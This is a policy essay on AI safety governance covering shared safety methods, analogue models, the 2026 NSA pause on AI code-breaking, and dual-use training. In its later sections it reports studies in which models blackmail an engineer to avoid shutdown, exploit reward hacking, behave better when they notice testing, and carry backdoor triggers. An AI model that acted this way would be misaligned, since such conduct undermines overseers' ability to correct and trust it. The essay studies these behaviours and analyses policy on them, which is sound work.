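Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a way for outsiders to work on safety without making companies reveal their methods. All four work at Martian, an AI company. Under their plan, a developer that releases a frontier model would also have to release a small "analogue" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The developer would train the analogue on the same data, teach it to imitate the larger model and release it under an open licence one to three months after the larger model. Researchers could then look for safety methods on the analogue, and the developer could apply what they found to the original.

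They estimate that an analogue with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a frontier developer could easily afford it.

The plan's success depends on whether methods that work on the small model also work on the large one. The main evidence concerns steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers found a vector that stopped a 0.5-billion-parameter model from responding to a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. When they translated the vector for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, vectors from models of 1 or 3 billion parameters worked about as well in an 8-billion-parameter model as vectors made for that model.

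In those tests the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller. With an analogue at 5% of the original's size, the ratio would be 20, and at 0.5% it would be 200. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a small model's answers, and they say this recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance. In its own summary, OpenAI claimed less, saying that on language tasks the result came close to the level of GPT-3.5, an earlier model.

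Some failures may not occur in small models. Amodei wrote that trying to solve alignment with the weak models of 2023 would have been like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Small models have improved since then, but a model that cannot carry out a long deception is still poorly suited to research on preventing deception.

The plan also conflicts with current worries about distillation. The companies want to stop foreign rivals from training models on their models' answers, but an analogue would be a model that a developer trained in this way and released for anyone to download. The analogue would be much weaker than the original, and the plan requires a security check before release. Analogues could well help with research on simple faults, but they would not give a competitor the methods that a developer already uses on its largest models.

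### How pesticide law puts a price on safety data

Since 1972, American pesticide law has let a company rely on a competitor's safety studies if it offers to pay for them. To register a pesticide with the EPA, a company must supply studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies by the time its dispute with the agency reached the Supreme Court. If a later company repeated the studies for the same ingredient, it would waste money without making anyone safer.

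Congress revised the terms in 1978. For ten years after a company registers a new active ingredient, nobody else may rely on its studies without permission. After that, others may rely on them but must pay compensation until fifteen years after the company submitted the data. If the two sides cannot agree on the amount, either can start binding arbitration, and courts can overturn the result only for fraud or similar misconduct. An owner that refuses to take part loses the right to payment, and a later applicant that refuses loses its registration. The statute has no formula for the price, so arbitrators can divide the cost of the studies or base the payment on the advantage of reaching the market sooner.

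Under pesticide law, the EPA can let a later company rely on an earlier company's safety studies without seeing them, so the system transfers no know-how. That works because the same chemical has the same effects whoever makes it. A safety test on one company's AI model is much weaker evidence about another company's model, so the second company needs the method itself. Pesticide law is useful for AI mainly as an example of how to set a price and settle disputes.

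It also produced the leading case on when the government must pay for taking a trade secret. Monsanto claimed compensation under the Constitution, arguing that the EPA was taking its property by disclosing its data and letting rivals rely on them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property of this kind. An owner who can no longer exclude others from a secret has lost what made it valuable. Whether the government owed anything depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

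- Before October 1972 the law made no promise of exclusive use, so Monsanto could not count on it and the government owed nothing.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law guaranteed that rivals could not use trade secrets without consent. Breaking that guarantee was a taking if the arbitrators' award did not cover the loss.
- From October 1978 Monsanto knew that others could rely on its data later, and it chose to apply for registration on those terms. The government owed nothing beyond what the statute provided.

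The Court also accepted that helping competitors enter the market could count as a public use. The government may therefore force a company to share a trade secret with its rivals, as long as it pays any compensation it owes.

A duty to share AI safety methods without compensation would be harder to defend in court than the pesticide law. Paying developers for the methods would avoid most of the problem. Developers created their existing methods in private, with no warning that they might have to share them, so an order to hand them over looks like a taking. For future methods, the government could announce the terms in advance and attach them to a licence to sell advanced models, but later decisions limit even that approach. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients for publication, although the companies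 could have avoided it by leaving the state. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could grant in exchange for growers' property. It distinguished Monsanto's case partly because pesticides are dangerous. Frontier models probably have more in common with pesticides than with raisins, but no court has decided the point.

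### Designing a duty to share

Suppose a frontier model developer finds a way to train coding agents to stop faking test results. A law that made it share the method with competitors would first have to define which methods it covers. "Safety methods" is too vague, because the company could deny that its method is one. A more workable rule would cover any method that a developer cites to its regulator as a reason why a model is safe enough to release, since the developer would then identify the method itself.

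A company required to share a safety method would have to hand over enough for a competent engineer at another company to get the same result. This would include the training examples or the program that generates them, the settings, the tests, the known side effects and a short history of the versions that failed. The company would not have to supply the model or the rest of its training recipe.

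The method would go to other frontier developers that ask for it and can protect it. Publication should remain an option, but some methods are dangerous to publish because they show how to defeat a safeguard. Each recipient's security would need to be checked before the method is shared. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that 11 of the 16 companies had kept any part of their promise to protect their models from theft. Some of those companies did not develop large models, however, and others may have had protections they did not describe.

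The price matters most for future research. Suppose the method cost 10 million dollars to develop and saves its developer 6 million, and would save each of the four other companies 5 million. If all five split the cost equally, each of the others pays 2 million and the developer comes out ahead:

6 + (4 × 2) − 10 = 4 million

But safety research often fails. If only one project in two succeeds, the developer spends 20 million for every method that works, and a fee based on the successful project alone leaves it with a loss:

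6 + (4 × 2) − 20 = −6 million

The fee therefore has to cover a share of the cost of failures. If the five companies split the full 20 million, each recipient pays 4 million for something worth 5 million to it, and the developer gains 2 million. Equal shares would be hard on a small company, as Wright-Martin's minimum fee was on small aircraft makers, so the law could base shares on revenue instead.

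Pesticide law's ten years of exclusive use would make no sense for AI safety methods. A method may be obsolete in two years, and rivals' models would lack the safeguard in the meantime. It would be better to pay the developer more and give it no exclusive period.

The companies would have perhaps thirty days to agree on a fee. If they failed, arbitrators with technical knowledge would set one. The recipient would get the method immediately, without waiting for the fee to be settled. To discourage inflated claims, the arbitrators could cap each fee at what the recipient would have had to spend to develop the method independently.

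Someone must also judge whether the handover is complete, which the American Antitrust Institute thought too hard for government lawyers. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted are better placed to judge this, because they would have access to training processes as well as finished models. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. Evaluators at the receiving company could check whether the method produces roughly the promised result. The law could delay half the fee until it did, giving the developer a reason to include the small adjustments that make the method work.

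Documents alone will often not be enough for a recipient to use a method, as American dye makers found with their German patents. The developer should therefore also have to provide a fixed amount of its engineers' time, say forty working days for each recipient, at a set daily rate. The engineers could demonstrate the method on a small open model, so that neither company has to show the other its best system. An evaluator should attend these meetings and keep the conversation away from prices and release dates, because such talks can spread to other subjects, as they did when the car makers' meetings covered both devices and regulation.

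### Less research, or research under another name

A company that can use its rivals' methods has less reason to develop its own, as with the aircraft pool and the smog agreement. The fee only partly solves this problem, because arbitrators will sometimes set it too low. A demanding performance standard would help more, as it did with pollution controls.

A company could also avoid sharing a safety method by calling it a performance improvement, or by mixing it so thoroughly into its general training that nobody could separate it. The rule about what the law covers gives some protection, because a company that hid the method could not cite it as evidence that its model was safe. But current disclosure laws let a company describe its safeguards in general terms and release the model without that evidence, so a duty to share would be easy to evade until a regulator could refuse a weak safety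 case. Even then, the rule would not settle what to do about dual-use techniques, where the developer may have good reason to fear that sharing would make its rivals' models more capable.

Payment could also discourage free publication. Companies now give away papers and tools to build their reputations and attract recruits, but they might hold them back if a private transfer earned several million dollars. Pesticide law offers a solution. The public can generally obtain the health and safety studies, but a rival that relies on them to register a product owes compensation. An AI developer could likewise publish a method for anyone to study and collect a fee from each competitor that cited it to a regulator.

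## The 2026 pause on AI code-breaking research

In the autumn of 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) asked leading American AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption. The agency issued no known order, so the request was formally the mildest kind of secrecy measure. But it went further than a secrecy order in one respect, because the NSA wanted the companies to stop making discoveries rather than keep them secret.

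Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. Anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read private messages or forge digital signatures. Cryptographers look for these shortcuts and usually publish them, so that people can stop using systems that have been broken. Much of the internet still depends on older systems that a large enough quantum computer could break, although nobody is known to have built one. Governments and companies are gradually replacing these systems with "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematical problems.

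### From private warnings to a public one

Anthropic was still publishing code-breaking results on 28 July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The companies gave the government a more alarming account in private, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report that names no sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations had been going on since the summer, and the administration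 asked the companies to pause.

On 6 December, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The Jerusalem Post ran the story as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. According to the story, Google's work had effectively come to a standstill in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. The story gives no date for OpenAI's pause, but *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) puts it in November.

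VandeHei, by contrast, writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Neither account explains exactly what the pause covered, so both could be accurate if a company stopped some projects and continued others. The date of the request is also uncertain. Wheatley places it in the week of the NSA's public warning in December, which cannot be right if Anthropic stopped in October at the agency's request. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the request was weeks old. The newspaper's unnamed sources also said that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

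On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Many people confused this work with the findings that the companies were withholding. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, distinguishes the two in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He reports that outside cryptographers found the lattice research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the weaknesses they are withholding are unrelated to the lattice papers. It is unclear how Anthropic could publish this work a month or more into the pause. It may have finished the research earlier, or the NSA may have objected only to research on encryption already in use.

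On 2 December, the NSA (2026) publicly warned operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use. Officials did not say which ones. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the faster switch the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

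In their joint statement of 5 December, which did not mention a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses separately. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They were switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

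### The rules the NSA is reported to be weighing

Reuters' two sources also described rules that the agency had drafted for future work and shared with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography research.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

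Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, repeats the story but notes that The Next Web has not independently verified it. The evidence that the rules exist therefore comes from two anonymous sources.

The clearance rule would have the largest effect. Governments often require clearances for private staff who do sensitive government work, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The companies employ researchers from many countries, and American clearances are generally open only to citizens. Experts Wheatley cites expect that foreign staff would have to stop working on the research, even the parts they had written themselves.

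Giving the NSA a first look at results resembles the voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in the early 1980s, except that the NSA would see a result before any journal did. The limits on commercial users would probably have the least effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already restricting what their models will do.

The companies may not have felt free to refuse the original request. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June had also shown how quickly an export rule could restrict a company's models. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to comply with a request it could legally refuse.

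### Which power could turn the request into an order

Patent secrecy would be nearly useless, because a company that finds a weakness in a cipher does not need to apply for a patent. It would also have trouble getting one, because American law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics.

Classification looks more promising, but the presidential order that governs most government secrets lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A private company's discovery therefore does not become secret just because it is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons information, but Congress has passed no equivalent for cryptography.

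The reported proposals could close that gap by agreement. If a small team at Anthropic worked for the NSA under contract, it would produce its findings for the government, which could then classify them. Researchers with access to classified material must also sign an agreement not to disclose it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise against a former intelligence officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The researchers would have to consent, but a company could make signing a condition of working on cryptography.

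Section 798 of Title 18, a criminal statute, might apply without anyone's consent. It forbids people to publish classified information about the codes and cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government. Information is classified under the statute if an agency has specifically designated it for limited distribution on national security grounds, and the definition does not depend on who produced it. Prosecutors could argue that the statute covers a weakness in a cipher that the government uses. There is no well-known case of prosecutors trying this against a mathematician over independent work, and a court would probably read the statute narrowly to avoid a conflict with free speech. Mark and Scher explain that officials often resolve leaks informally because a prosecution could reveal more of the secret.

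Export controls are the most practical of the existing powers. The Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June, requiring a licence before a company shares code-breaking results with any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. That would do much of what the clearance rule is meant to do. The exemption for fundamental research would not help a company that intends to keep its results to itself. But American staff could continue the work, and the rules generally do not cover information that is already public. A company that decided to publish might escape them unless the government tried to control publication, as it did with encryption software in the 1990s.

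The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government contracts ahead of a company's other work, allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and demand information about industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the information power to make AI developers report on large training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The same power could support a duty to tell the NSA about findings. Using the Act to ban research would be much harder. The government might claim that allocating facilities includes denying computers to code-breaking research, but Congress wrote the Act mainly to get things produced.

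A court might reject such a stretched reading under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that the government would need new legislation to classify AI research or to make companies seek approval for their models. A narrow rule on code-breaking might raise a smaller question than the broad schemes they examine, but none of the four powers clearly lets the NSA order a private company to stop looking for mathematical weaknesses.

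### The encryption fight of the 1990s

If Congress did pass such a law, it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest test comes from the government's last attempt to control cryptography. At the start of the 1990s, export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon of war. American companies could easily export only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. An eavesdropper who tries every 40-bit key has to check at most

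2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

whereas a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days with borrowed computer time. American companies were selling customers abroad a product that a determined amateur could defeat, while foreign competitors were free to offer something better. The government largely gave up in January 2000. The damage lasted longer, since researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

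A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post says the proposed clearance rule could be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since those controls, which ultimately failed. Their failure is less discouraging for the NSA than it sounds, because strong encryption was already public in the 1990s and millions of customers wanted it. Very few people know the 2026 findings, and no ordinary business needs them in its products.

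### *Bernstein* and free speech

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program, and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish the program, and he sued in 1995. A federal district court ruled the next year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. It then held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards.

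A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a prompt ruling from a judge. The court withdrew the decision to let more of its judges rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did, so *Bernstein* is not binding. Mark and Scher add that its reasoning was narrow, because it protected code that researchers used to communicate with one another. But another appeals court ruled in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

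A paper describing a weakness in a cipher is more obviously speech than Bernstein's program was. An order to withhold it would be what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint, which courts allow only if publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. A trial judge accepted such an argument in the *Progressive* case, about the hydrogen bomb. If the government tried to withhold the 2026 findings, it would have to explain why it had announced that they pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Its lawyers could answer that the findings pose no such threat only while the methods stay secret. That answer might succeed for a working attack on encryption that banks rely on, but it would be weak for a theorem that nobody yet knows how to exploit.

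Congress could make a first-look rule easier to defend against the Ninth Circuit's objections by giving the NSA thirty days to examine a finding and requiring the agency to justify any longer delay in court. An open-ended duty to wait for the agency's permission would repeat the faults of the old licensing system.

A ban on research might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a ban on publication, since a company that uses thousands of AI agents to search for a weakness is acting as well as communicating. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic research, and probably to protect commercial research less strongly.

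The limits on commercial users raise a different problem. Mark and Scher argue that text a person generates with a language model is likely to count as that person's speech. A law that made models refuse questions about ciphers could therefore burden users' rights. A company may voluntarily impose the same refusal, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. But officials may not privately threaten a company into doing so, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not coerce private businesses into suppressing other people's speech. Someone would have to sue and prove coercion, which is difficult when nobody has published the request.

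### The case for holding the research back

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. AI companies are largely responsible for their own security, and a thief who takes a finished result avoids most of the effort of finding it. A pause reduces the number of new discoveries that could be stolen, but it doesn't protect existing findings, and a thief who stole the model could use it to search for more. Better security would protect both the findings and the models, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

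Replacing weak encryption also takes time. The NSA warns that some of it sits in hardware that nobody can update, so owners may have to replace the equipment. It adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how these delays combine. Secrets are at risk if

years to finish the switch + years the secrets must last > years until an attacker can break the old system

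Suppose the switch takes three years, the secrets must last for ten, and an attacker will need eight years to find a way in. Messages sent just before the switch ends must stay secret until year 13, but the attacker can read them from year 8, so they are exposed for five years. A pause that delayed the attacker by two years would reduce the exposure to three years, as would finishing the switch two years earlier.

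The rule supports a pause only if the pause delays the attacker. An American pause might delay someone who was waiting to steal or read American results, but it would do little to slow a foreign laboratory producing its own. The pause also cannot protect messages for longer than the delay lasts. Its main value is to give people time to change their systems, so it needs to come with a credible warning that they should.

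Sam Altman of OpenAI defends the government's role rather than the pause itself. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's Reuters story, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that it gets to determine how such work happens and "who sees what when". A good argument for this is that the NSA knows which adversaries are collecting which messages, and a company does not. But Altman's argument is only about who should decide. It does not show that stopping the research is the right decision, or explain why the NSA should decide rather than Congress or a civilian agency.

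### Discovery elsewhere and the needs of defenders

Cryptographers and companies have mostly attacked the restrictions as self-defeating. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that by 7 December both industry leaders and independent experts were insisting that research controls would hurt national security. Anthropic and OpenAI borrow the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

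In 2026, two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the discoveries depended more on having a powerful enough model than on one team's unusual insight. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. They recruit from the same small group of experts and have similar amounts of computing power, so their discoveries are weaker evidence about what a laboratory in another country could do.

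Wheatley reports that some experts estimate the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. If that applied to code-breaking, a pause that began in mid-October would use up the whole lead by mid-January. The lead in code-breaking is probably longer, because the American companies thought they would need a great deal of computing power to go further, and export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. Still, even a one-year lead would be shorter than the time many organisations need to replace their encryption.

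Defenders also need the research. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed Anthropic's July results (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was just then choosing and adopting new systems. Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK, for example, while it was still only a candidate, so nobody had to replace it.

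The best argument against a broad pause is that foreign intelligence agencies may be the first to find flaws in post-quantum standards if the most capable American models stop testing them. Governments are telling everyone to move quickly to these standards, and a flaw would do far less damage if found before the move than after. A pause limited to older encryption would avoid this risk. Anthropic's publication of the lattice papers is consistent with such a limit, but the reported rules don't distinguish between older and post-quantum encryption.

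A small team working with the NSA could continue the tests in secret, but other experts would struggle to check its results. Green's post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running the code. For a subtler improvement, a computer may be able to check the proof, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. A mistake could go unnoticed for a long time if only a few people with clearances could see the work.

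Outsiders would also have to trust the NSA to tell them about a flaw that it could use for spying. Soghoian told Reuters that with the agency, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The government's formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian considers biased. Under a first-look rule, the NSA would learn of every important weakness before the people who need to fix it. A deadline for telling the makers of the affected systems would reduce that danger, but the press reports do not mention one.

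### The warning as a disclosure

The NSA could not urge people to replace their encryption without revealing something about the discoveries. Its announcement confirmed that AI had found weaknesses in systems in use, so a foreign laboratory can infer that a similar search is likely to be worthwhile. The guidance also listed several encryption methods for operators of sensitive systems to remove, as Matishak and Martin report. Outside experts promptly compared the listed methods to work out which discovery had prompted the guidance. Their guesses may be wrong, but a foreign intelligence agency can make the same comparison with more staff. The companies seem to have considered this risk when they decided to withhold even the exact timing of their discoveries.

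The warning also gave defenders too little information. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto that such NSA announcements were "quite rare", so people naturally looked for the worst explanation. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had to explain that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, published a short statement that also named no algorithms.

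Soghoian fears that people will rush to upgrade everything at once, which would cost more than a planned switch and could take important systems down. Administrators can't replace the weak systems first if they don't know which ones are weak. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk being cut off from further information if they speak. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk publicly, and he wants the standards institute, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. The cryptographers could tell administrators which systems to replace first without explaining how to attack them. Attackers would learn where to look, but they have probably already learned much of this from the NSA's list.

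## Telling AI safety methods from capability advances

A duty to share safety methods and a power to keep capability advances secret both require an official who can tell which of the two a technique is. This is fairly easy for code-breaking, because a better attack on a cipher does not make an AI model behave better. But many training techniques are dual-use, meaning they improve both the safety and the capability of an AI system, and the balance between the two can change years after publication.

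### Differential technology development

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Differential technology development* that governments and research funders try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Delaying or halting a technology that increases a risk may help, as may speeding up technologies that reduce it. The risk-reducing technologies include safety technologies, which make the risky one less dangerous, defensive technologies, which protect people from it, and substitutes, which offer similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does.

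The approach may be very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities in order to make aggressive war impractical. Even that knowledge probably helped attackers too, since a ruler whose city is secure can spare more soldiers for an attack.

Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Another difficulty is that protection may depend on the dangerous technology. If researchers can learn to control very capable models only by working on them, then slowing capability research also slows safety research.

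### How an alignment method made chatbots useful

Training from human feedback began as alignment research. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a model to predict the answers, and trained the robot to score well on those predictions. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons.

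Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often continued the text of a request instead of answering it. People preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and most of its rivals soon trained chatbots in much the same way.

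A rival that adopted the method therefore gained both a better-behaved model and a product it could sell. The method worked on other companies' models too, although each company had to collect its own human judgements. An official who read the 2017 paper closely could still have classified it as pure safety research, because no language model was yet good enough to show the method's commercial value.

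Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had been worthwhile anyway. He thought other people would soon have trained models in similar ways, and that holding back would mostly have led to a more sudden jump in capabilities later. If he is right, sharing the method caused only the harm that came from having capable chatbots somewhat earlier, which is much less than all the harm that chatbots do.

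Some alignment research measures success by gains in capability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes experiments in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. Two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, and Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The experiments used small open models, so the method may not work as well on a frontier model. If it did, any developer could use it to get more capability out of poor training data.

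### Reading and testing models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. For example, Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders turn a model's internal numbers into readable text. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic used them to audit Claude models before release. A rival could use such a tool to look for hidden intentions in its own model, but also to find out why that model fails at ordinary tasks.

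Interpretability can also suggest better model designs. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Stanford researchers soon used tests of this ability to help design H3, a language model that could generate text faster than standard ones. Such benefits seem modest so far. A rival could probably apply the same methods to its own model, but would have to train a new tool, because the original fits one model's internal numbers.

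Dangerous-capability tests are easier to transfer because a developer can run the same test on any model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a biological weapons test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The testers then measure how much the model raises the success rate. A rival gains little capability from the test, though a terrorist might learn from its details which steps matter.

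A test can also lose its value once developers know it. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers put models in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut the model down, and released their methods so that others could build on them. But newer models' training data may include descriptions of the test. When Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reused the dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why*, they worked mainly with models whose initial training predated the publication. A regulator could avoid this problem by giving a test to developers without publishing it, although some developers might then train their models to pass it.

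### Training that reduced misbehaviour

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in such dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

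A very different set of examples, in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement with only a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of alignment, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass the original test.

Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A rival that knew only that Anthropic trains its models on ethical advice would have missed most of the effect, much as American chemists did when they worked from German patents.

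A rival would gain little capability from the advice data, which do not make a model better at coding or mathematics. It might win more business customers, but it would do so by making its model safer. A second method in the same study is easier to abuse. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. A developer could presumably use such documents to make a model loyal to a company or a government.

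Whether these methods work on a rival's model is less certain. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently, and that details they have not documented may matter. Some signs are encouraging. A Hacker News commenter, zozbot234, lists versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models that the document research produced. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in a model's training data affects the model's alignment.

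But training on documents has limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to get a high score. This can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Training on documents convinced a model that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, but did not prevent the worse behaviour elsewhere. Instructions to the same effect during training did prevent it. An official should therefore ask for a trial on the recipient's model before assuming a method will help there.

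### Why algorithmic improvements matter

Algorithmic improvements, which are better ways to design and train a model or prepare its data, are the hardest capability advances to control. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published measurements of the company's models, including some it had not released. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

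California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's findings. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run crossing that threshold. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource, because companies also need it to run experiments and produce training data.

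Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much computing power better methods save. They used the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. Within families of Llama models that shared a training recipe, multiplying the computing power by about 2.7 added 0.168 points on average. Leading models also gained about 0.297 points a year that extra computing power could not explain. The yearly saving is therefore

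e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. If the central figure is about right, a company that obtained a year's worth of its rivals' methods would gain as much as it would from having six times as many chips for its training run.

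The gain from a method depends on who obtains it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group would gain little from it, while a well-funded rival would gain a lot.

An advance in capability can also improve safety. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's misbehaviour scores for four recent models, where a lower score is better. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, with the others in between. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing when it was being tested. If the pattern holds, an order to keep a better training recipe secret could leave rivals with models that behave worse.

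### Measuring a technique, or sharing everything

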